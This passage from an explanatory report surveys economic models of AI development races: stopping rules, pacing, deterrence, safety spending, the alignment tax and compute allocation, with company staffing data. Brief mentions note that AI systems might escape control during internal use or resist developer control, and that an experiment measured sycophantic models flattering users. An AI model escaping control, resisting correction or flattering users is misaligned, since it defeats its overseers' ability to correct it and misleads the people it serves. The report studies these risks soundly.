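In the paper's numerical example, racing forever becomes self-enforcing only if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. That is very long, because at a hazard of 1 per unit, a disaster would hit two racing firms after one unit on average. A safe stop by both firms is worth about 10 times a firm's current profits and racing is worth about 1.2 times, so even a small chance that the rival notices soon makes stopping worthwhile.

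Distrust can do more harm. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. At high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls rapidly as trust grows.

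The amount of trust required varies a great deal. With immediate news and the numbers above, a firm needs to believe there is at least about a 5 percent chance that its rival is rational. But that example combines a very high hazard with strong competition. If the hazard is 0.55, barely above the proportional gain of 0.5, and a rival's progress costs a firm 5 percent of its profits per unit instead of 25, the minimum rises to about 42 percent.

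Better information can even make cooperation harder. If two firms agree to stop on the same day, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other stopped. Faster news means a firm loses less by waiting for proof, so the agreement can break down. In the first example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. When the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, they can still stop together. When it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.6, a firm's rival learns of its stop so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help, but only within a narrow range of low trust.

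### When firms can pause and start again

The proof of the upper limit assumes that stopping is permanent. Real companies can resume development after stopping, so the limit does not apply to them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a second model, in which two firms can choose any speed from zero to full at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger unless the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that current safety knowledge can handle, and the hazard then rises with the size of the gap. The firms can therefore pace, which here means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

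Which outcome occurs depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. (These are equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. If firms can also reward and punish past behaviour, more outcomes are possible.) The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, they both prefer the race. β does not appear in the upper cutoff because that cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever it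 does, so the firm cannot avoid the harm from its rival's progress by slowing down.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example where a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced. If both firms paced from a level start, each would get 16 percent more than from racing. Some public remarks by AI executives are consistent with this region. *Racing to Ruin* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. An executive gives up nothing by saying this, so it is weak evidence about what either company would do.

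Faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by waiting for safety to keep up. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.45 whenever capability is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and only racing is an equilibrium. If it advances at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. But in this model safety research happens outside the firms, and neither firm can pay to speed it up.

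Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not pace from every starting point. If capability is already far enough ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and leaving the firms exposed for too long. This is close to the claim that developers grow more reckless as danger increases, but the cause here is the backlog of safety work, not the size of the prize ahead.

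#### Threats and hidden models

Firms that remember past behaviour can enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. The threat works only if the other side believes it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies such a threat in a 36-month pause between governments. In one scenario, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for cooperating throughout. The leader would therefore rather keep waiting than respond to a cheater, so its threat is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough. After 10.4 months, the agreement is no longer sustainable at the assumed cost of monitoring. In a milder scenario, the threat is credible from the first day, but there is less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement hardly gets started at the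 same monitoring cost. Deterrence therefore seems to require a danger that is neither too great nor too small.

Secrecy makes such threats weaker. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company may not know how far ahead a rival is. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. A firm that breaks an agreement can race unobserved during the delay and keep the lead it gains. When the hazard is in the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is below some maximum.

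The longest delay at which pacing can be sustained can range from months to years. In a hypothetical example, full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.7 a year and lowers its rival's at 0.5, safety advances half as fast, and the discount rate is 0.3. Pacing can then be sustained with delays of up to about 25 months if the hazard is 0.20 a year, but the limit is less than five months if the hazard is 0.12.

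Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten or remove the delay by reporting internal progress. This would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium however long the delay is. Their model assumes that an AI system poses no danger until its developer deploys it. If systems could escape control during internal use, secrecy would hide some of the danger as well as the developer's lead.

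### Racing at an expected loss

In a bleaker model, the risk of disaster might not deter competitors at all, however terrible the disaster would be. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players, either countries or companies, deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. The first to deploy pays a cost and wins nearly everything if the system is safe. If it isn't, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

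Suppose the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, there is an 80 percent chance that the system is safe, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 24 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for deployment, which comes to −6. The follower wins nothing and still faces the risk, so it expects −20. Each player would therefore rather lead, even at an expected loss. If each player loses 200 in a catastrophe instead, the figures become −26 and −40. The leader is still 14 better off because both players face the same risk.

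Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. In the example, players race to deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, although deployment doesn't break even until the prize is worth 37.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If the catastrophe costs 200, the break-even point rises to 62.5, but players still race once the prize exceeds 12.5. The pressure to deploy is even greater when each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, since going first then appears to protect the world.

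The cancellation depends on the assumption that someone will deploy. If neither player did, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than −6 or −20. Tan leaves out this option on the grounds that the race is already under way and the opponent's acceleration is the default. But Fudenberg and Koh examine whether rivals would hold back, and in their models a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows for restraint, in a model of two states. Pausing is in a state's own interest once it thinks the harm from losing control of superintelligence outweighs what it expects to gain from racing. A frontrunner that fears catastrophe and is confident of winning may pause, but both states race if they fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe. Tan's result is best read as applying to players who have given up on restraint by the other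 side.

Tan expects monitoring to ease the race at first and then make it worse. While each player can verify that the other is years from AGI, neither needs to rush. When monitoring shows that one is close, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Sharing the prize would weaken this temptation. In the first example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the prize would delay deployment until the players' combined expected benefits covered the expected harm. Tan also suggests making the leader deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

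Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result from a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A larger market has the opposite effect from the one in Fudenberg and Koh's cost-cutting example. The difference may depend on whether the extra money already belongs to firms or goes to whoever wins, and in AI some of it does each.

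### How much faster than a common rule?

The models so far show the direction of effects more than their size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify how competition affects developers' speed, but not how close they go to a threshold. In the model, three developers all advance, without ever stopping, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while the share for safety research is fixed at 5 percent. When the developers race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

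Only the 69 months and the 6 percent are results of Gan's model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research. Gan then calculates that, for this to be their best choice, a year's head start must multiply a developer's odds of winning the market by 2.5. The model therefore shows what would have to be true if developers were racing, and how much a common rule would change, but it cannot show that they are racing.

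The difference comes from how each developer values a month of delay, during which safety research can reduce the danger. Under the common rule, waiting a month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A developer acting alone causes only a third of the total hazard but gets the full benefit of its own speed, so it waits only if the reduction is three times as large, 0.75 points. Fear of losing the market raises that requirement by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3, and so accounts for most of the pressure to hurry in this calibration.

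The common rule is extreme because developers would put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research. They would rely almost entirely on growth in total computing power, which the model assumes doubles every six months whatever they do. The total would grow nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months, and it is hard to see who would pay for that while models barely improved. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, developers would take 30 months to reach it and the risk would be 47 percent.

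If only one developer adopts the common rule's share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race in this model. If every developer published its findings immediately, however, they would all slow to the common rule's pace, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would bring the shared danger closer for all of them. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

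The calibration fails if the journey at full speed takes less than about 13 months, because no level of concern about arriving first then makes 50 percent the developers' best choice. A shorter journey packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month with a dangerous model is riskier, and hurrying shortens the exposure. With the original level of concern and a journey of 9 or 12 months, the developers put everything except the safety share into capability research. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when they reach the final milestone. If more capable systems remain dangerous, hurrying does not make them safer.

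The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the shared hazard would then push developers past the assumed 50 percent even without a contest for the market. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the chance at full speed, but a developer that believed them might race hard even with no fear of its rivals. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the calibration works. The risk is then 25 percent under racing and 3.8 percent under the common rule, and Gan attributes 44 percent of the difference to the contest, down from 65 percent in the main case.

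### Nobody knows the hazard

Developers in all of these models have a reliable estimate of the danger, which real developers lack. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has said 20 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Even if these people agreed exactly, a developer could not work out from an overall probability how dangerous the next AI model is. It also could not easily calculate how much a delay would reduce the danger because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

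Mistakes about the hazard can matter as much as competition. If the first monopolist in the table thinks the hazard is half what it really is, it stops at t = 7 instead of t = 5. It believes it has taken a 26 percent risk, but the actual risk is 45 percent. When several developers make separate estimates, the one that most underestimates the hazard tends to go furthest, even if the estimates are right on average. That developer may continue even after a more cautious rival stops.

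Surviving can also make developers bolder. Suppose a developer thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.20 per step, an average of 0.11. After ten steps without a disaster, the higher figure looks much less likely, and the average falls below 0.05. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out by assuming that the hazard never falls as technology advances. But a developer that is unsure how dangerous its work is has good reason to lower its estimate as it survives more steps. A developer that expected to gain 0.08 per step would refuse the first step, judged on its own, but might well go further than a rival that had already survived ten.

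## Does going closer lead a developer to spend less on safety, or more?

A developer that has decided to keep advancing still has to choose how much to spend on safety. Economic models differ on whether that amount falls or rises as it advances, mostly because they assume different effects of safety spending: slowing a developer down in a race, protecting a valuable business, or making a better product.

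### Safety as a handicap in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of why developers might cut safety spending. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

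Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

If two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5. (Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real developers were close to this level of ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.) If one team lowered its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the extra percentage point would gain the team 0.005. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster would be a percentage point higher, so it would lose 0.005. The gain and the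 loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

With five teams, the same cut still adds about one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. But each team wins only a fifth of the time, so it loses less from the extra risk. The teams cut safety to s = 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. For n uninformed teams, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

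The table gives the chance of disaster for three levels of information.

| Teams | e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Information usually increases the danger because teams can see when a risk is worth taking. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2. It will win only if its rival is even weaker, so it has little to lose by cutting safety.

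If developers have full information, disaster is more likely when the race is close. Suppose the leader has capability 1.6, its rival has 1.2, and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3, and would prefer a 30 percent chance of success to losing. The leader must therefore drop to 0.4, where the rival could catch up only by giving up safety altogether. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent. If the lead were 0.1 instead of 0.4, it would be 90 percent.

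Both patterns have exceptions. In the last row of the table, with low enmity and a small range of capabilities, two teams are safer when each knows both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

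#### What a bigger prize does

The teams in this model choose their safety level once and do not approach a threshold, so the model bears on the third link only indirectly. An increase in AI's value would not by itself change the teams' safety levels. If success were worth twice as much to everyone, whoever achieved it, both the gain and the loss from a safety cut would double.

The answer depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. Suppose winning is worth 10, a rival's success is worth 5 and a disaster is worth 0, which makes e = 0.5. Two uninformed teams with μ = 1 then choose complete safety. If the value of winning rises to 50 while that of a rival's success stays at 5, e rises to 0.9, safety falls to 0.56 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 44 percent. So growing gains near a critical threshold could well lead to safety cuts if those gains go mostly to whoever reaches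 it first.

Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge by every team to give away part of its winnings. If the teams in the example pledge half, and value the donations at 80 percent of the value of keeping the money, e falls from 0.9 back to 0.5. The teams return to complete safety, and each team's expected payoff more than doubles. Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. However, winning might make a team powerful enough to refuse to pay.

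People in a simplified race behave somewhat as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game can't show how a company with thousands of employees would act, but the result suggests watching the developers that trail as well as the one nearest the threshold.

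#### A crowded industry

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each new team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, instead holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. With more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed instead of safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

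Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but doesn't always make it more dangerous. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because they can fund both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the remaining ones. Simply restricting their computing power could backfire. The researchers also expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety.

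Competition can make firms deploy too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms choosing when to deploy a system that may be unsafe. If going first brings a large advantage, they deploy too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But a firm can also learn from what happens to a rival, so it may wait for the rival to deploy first. Whether a developer cuts safety to be first therefore depends on how much it would lose by being second, which may not be much if it can copy what worked.

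### When there is more to lose

The case for higher spending begins with the fact that a disaster destroys more when there is more to destroy. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, worked out what this implies for a whole society. Spending on safety, relative to spending on everything else, should equal the product of three numbers:

- how effective the spending is, measured as the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent;
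- the risk of extinction;
- the value of people's remaining lives, in years of their consumption.

With a rough lower guess of 0.01 for effectiveness, a 1 percent risk and lives worth 180 years of consumption, the recommended spending is 1.8 percent. Jones's full model recommends more because it implies that the spending works better. In its main case, society should spend 15.8 percent of its income every year for a decade. Halving the risk lowers that figure to 8.3 percent, and doubling it raises the figure to 23.2 percent. Valuing a life at $5 million instead of $10 million also gives 8.3 percent, while $15 million gives 20.2 percent.

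A company that cares only about profit can do a similar calculation, multiplying the effectiveness of safety spending by the risk of disaster and the value of the business. Suppose the business is worth $200 billion, the remaining risk is 2 percent, and 1 percent more safety spending reduces that risk by 0.25 percent. The company should spend $1 billion on safety. If its next models raise the value of the business to $1 trillion and the risk to 4 percent, it should spend $10 billion. Safety would then take a larger share of its budget, unless the total budget also grew tenfold. On this reasoning, developers nearing a critical threshold should spend far more on safety.

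But this reasoning holds only if the developer bears the loss and the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's model, society values the lives of all its members, while a company may value little beyond its own future profits. The best amount to spend in the model falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Because the formula multiplies the risk by the value at stake, a decision-maker who faced a 1 percent risk but counted only a tenth of the harm would also spend nothing.

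Great danger does not justify great spending if money can't reduce it. If spending could eliminate only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the best amount would again be zero. Jones ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions and found an average of 8.1 percent of income, but in a third of the simulations the answer was zero. Most of those combined a low risk with ineffective spending. A developer that thinks the critical threshold is close and safety research is hopeless might rationally cut its safety budget, with no rival pressing it at all. (It would also have a strong reason to stop, but that is a different decision.)

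The best amount to spend on safety can rise or fall as spending becomes more effective. In Jones's main case, spending a full year of society's income would eliminate half of the removable risk, and the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of income. If a full year's income would eliminate only 20 percent of that risk, the best amount is 7.2 percent. If it would eliminate 80 percent, the best amount is 12.5 percent, lower than in the main case because society needs less spending to get most of the benefit. A fall in spending could therefore mean that safety research has succeeded.

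### Will customers pay for safety?

A developer can have a reason to invest in safety, even without fearing a catastrophe, if its customers will pay for models that fail less often. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one AI company that supplies a model to several competing businesses. One might be a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The mistake damages the agency's reputation or leads to fines, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. This gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even if nobody ever blames it for an accident.

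Competition between the agencies increases their investment in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so together the agencies invest more than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it has to bargain over its fee, and the agencies keep part of the value of its safety work.

In Tsoy's formulas, a bigger market increases safety investment, but by a smaller proportion than sales. If doubling the amount of safety training halves the rate of accidents, a market four times as large leads each customer business to buy only twice as much safety training. The model then fails half as often per use, but people use it four times as much, so the number of accidents doubles. The safety share falls even though safety spending has risen, nobody has become more reckless, and there is no race. A falling safety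 share is therefore poor evidence for the third link on its own.

Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, which are harder for customers to judge than everyday failures. A travel agency notices when its chatbot gives bad advice and can estimate what that costs. It can't tell whether the model would resist its developer's control in some future situation, and most of the harm would fall on other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with medicines, where regulators require extensive tests before a sale and doctors and patients strongly prefer proven products. Buyers of AI find safety hard to judge and may choose on features and performance instead.

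Where users can see the problem, they seem to prefer the safer product. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested demand for sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them. People who used a more sycophantic version of a model rated it 0.07 points less useful than those who used the ordinary version, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for another task. These differences are small, but a company would have gained nothing by making its model flatter people more. Users' preference for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 over its older GPT-4o was larger, at 0.18 points and 5.6 percentage points.

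### What safety costs in performance

A developer's temptation to cut safety depends on what it gains by doing so. Part of that gain is avoiding the alignment tax, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A drop from 80 to 77 is a tax of 3 points, and a rise from 80 to 81 is a tax of −1. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) makes the same comparison for reasoning alone, and counts no tax if a model reasons at least as well as before.

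Researchers have often found a positive tax in reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites 2025 work in which safety training weakened such models' reasoning, as well as attempts to reduce the loss. One group froze, during safety training, the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. Another got a better trade-off by training on shorter chains of reasoning.

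Other methods barely reduce a model's capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic data to the text a model learns from in its first stage of training, to make it better aligned. It reports a "marginal effect on general capabilities" and suggests that minor changes could deal with it. The method also needs no new algorithm, which makes developers more likely to adopt it. The sycophancy experiment arguably found a negative tax, since the less flattering model was also slightly more useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) surveys the evidence and concludes that results depend on how researchers train and test the models, and that nobody should assume a loss of capability is unavoidable.

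Capability training can also damage safety, which is the counterpart of the tax. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examines this in two models, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It identifies one direction in each model's internal activity that separates refusals from other answers, and another that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. In the middle and later layers, the two directions pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine of about −0.13 (0 would mean unrelated, and −1 opposite). So pushing a model toward better reasoning also pushes it slightly away from safety. If the same is true of much larger models, developers will need to continue some safety work just to keep models as safe as they are now, and a constant safety budget could have the effect of a cut.

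*Racing to the Precipice* suggests how much a lower safety tax might help. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, this would reduce the chance of disaster from 33 to 8 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and from 42 to 23 percent if each team knows both teams' capabilities. With no tax, a team would gain nothing by cutting safety.

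The published measurements cover only a model's test scores, so the tax they report could approach zero even if safety work still took a lot of time and staff.

### Who gives up the computing power?

Developers use a large part of their computing power to serve customers, and could move some of that to safety research instead of drawing on capability research. Much of the argument about racing assumes that more safety means slower progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources for a single developer under a regulator. It has the same starting point as Gan's racing model: 18 months at full speed, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and computing power split between capability research (50 percent), safety research (5 percent) and customers (45 percent).

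If safety research takes computing power only from customers, every new level of capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of service. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent, or to 14 percent if the chance at full speed is 25 percent. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers these chances by less than one more percentage point for the same loss of service.

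A developer could therefore approach the threshold at full speed and spend much more on safety, and the danger would fall by about a third. But Gan's regulator imposes this. A company acting alone would have to disappoint paying customers, and some would go to a rival.

A developer can take computing power for safety from serving customers or from capability research. Which costs it less depends on what happens to the chips once capability research is finished. If they can immediately serve customers, every month of delay is expensive, and the computing power for safety should come from serving customers. If they can't, delay costs little, and some should come from capability research too. Taking it from capability research also costs less if that research already uses more than 64 percent of computing power. By Gan's reading of one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of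 its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

Knowledge gained early makes every later step safer, so under Gan's main assumptions a regulator should spend heavily at the start and let safety research shrink relative to customer use as the end approaches. This looks like the pattern the third link predicts, but for the opposite reason. Total safety spending could still rise, because the developer's computing power keeps growing. Early spending is less attractive if safety research becomes much more productive once better models can help with it. Anyone who saw the safety share fall near a threshold would want to know how much the developer had spent beforehand.

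### Safeguards that let developers go further

More safety spending may not make anyone safer if the developer uses the extra margin to advance. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare this to a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

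Their argument about AI has the same structure. AI will at some point fail seriously, which they define as killing at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. People should not do what they expect to make things worse, so they should not take safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, hoping to force defenders of AI safety to say which premise they reject.

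The weakest premise is that failure is certain. Suppose that without safeguards, a failure today would certainly kill 10,000 people, while with them there would instead be a 1 in 200 chance of a later failure that killed a million. The safeguards would halve the expected deaths. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the chance can't stay that low as AI grows more powerful, because safety depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does harm. But if developers use safeguards to make existing models safer and don't build more powerful ones, the first failure need not come at a higher level of power, or at all.

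Safeguards can backfire even when disaster isn't certain. Under Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule, a firm without a rival advances until the hazard rate exceeds its proportional gain in profit. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05 + 0.01t at technology level t, and a safety breakthrough halves it at every level, at no cost to the firm. The table compares the outcomes if the firm keeps its old stopping point and if it chooses a new one.

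| Proportional gain | Chance of disaster before the breakthrough | After, if the firm stops where it did before | After, if it goes on to its new stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 − 0.02t | 31% at t = 5 | 17% | 26% at t = 7 |
| 0.20, never fading | 85% at t = 15 | 61% | 98% at t = 35 |

When gains fade, the firm gives up more than half of the extra safety to go further, but the world still ends up safer. The safety breakthrough makes disaster almost certain when gains don't fade, though going further is still rational by the firm's own standards because its expected profits rise about sevenfold. So if each step toward the threshold keeps multiplying profits, a developer could go too close because it has better safeguards, rather than by sacrificing them.

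Competing developers also give up part of the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's model of three racing developers, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if they kept to their old pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power devoted to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. For larger productivity improvements, faster racing cancels up to about a third of the safety gain.

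Rapid safety progress does not necessarily end a race either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can pause and restart, a leader that paces itself advances to a chosen distance beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, then waits for that knowledge or its rival to catch up. Each improvement in safety knowledge lets it advance again. When the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can develop.

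### A bigger safety budget or a slower race

Whether developers devote money or time to safety may matter more than the size of the budget. In the racing model, Gan imposes different safety shares on all three developers and compares racing with a common rule on speed.

| Share of computing power for safety | Share for capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
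|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Multiplying the safety share by five lowers the danger from racing by about 21 percentage points. Agreeing to go slowly lowers it by 69 points without any increase in the safety share. Once everyone is going slowly, multiplying the safety share by five lowers the danger by less than two more points.

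The larger share achieves so little partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Five times the share makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. Racing developers also put a larger share of their computing power into capability research. If they had kept it at 50 percent, Gan's other figures imply that the chance of catastrophe would be about 46 percent instead of 53.6 percent. When they spend 25 percent on safety, they put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave nothing for customers. No real company could do that for long, but the model doesn't count the revenue they would lose.

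Another assumption favours going slowly. Half of the normal growth in safety knowledge is assumed to take only time, not dedicated computing power, so a slow developer gets it without spending on it. If all of that growth depended on spending, time would be worth less and the budget would matter more. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, slowing down would only prolong the danger from models already in use, so developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

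The model also can't show whether developers would cut safety, because it fixes their safety shares in advance. If the developers could choose, they would move computing power from customers to safety, since they gain nothing from serving customers in the model and would lose the prize in a catastrophe. That result comes from the model's setup and doesn't predict what real developers would do.

### When to expect cuts and when to expect increases

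In all of these models, any reason to cut safety spending near a critical threshold comes from something else that changes on the way there, not from closeness itself.

| Change as developers get closer | Likely effect on safety spending |
|---|---|
| Winning becomes much better than coming second | Falls |
| The leaders draw level and know it | Falls |
| Developers lose hope that safety work reduces the danger | Falls, even without a rival |
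| The developer has more of its own to lose, and safety work still helps | Rises |
| Customers suffer from failures and can trace them to the model | Rises, but by less than sales |
| Safety work costs less speed or performance | Less reason to cut, but more reason to go further |

Several of these changes can happen at once and affect different kinds of safety. A successful developer has a growing reason to prevent failures its customers notice, such as bad advice, leaked data and agents that delete files. It has a weaker reason to pay for work on preventing loss of control of AI, since customers can't check that work and most of the harm would fall on others. If it is also in a close race, it has a reason to save time. Most likely, its safety budget will grow but make up a smaller share of total spending, more of that budget will go to reliability, and there will be less time for safety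 work on each model.

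## What do company budgets, computing power and staffing show?

AI companies publish little that would show whether successful developers let safety spending grow more slowly than their other spending, as the models suggest they might, and they have recently published less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks a transparency score for AI developers. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, and computing power was among the major gaps in disclosure.

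The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its survey for the index asked the companies to name their technical safety teams, separate work on current products from longer-term research, and estimate the number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. The table gives the answers of the five leading Western developers and of Z.ai, a Chinese company.

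| Company | Safety teams named | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards and others | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No number |
| Meta | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | No number |
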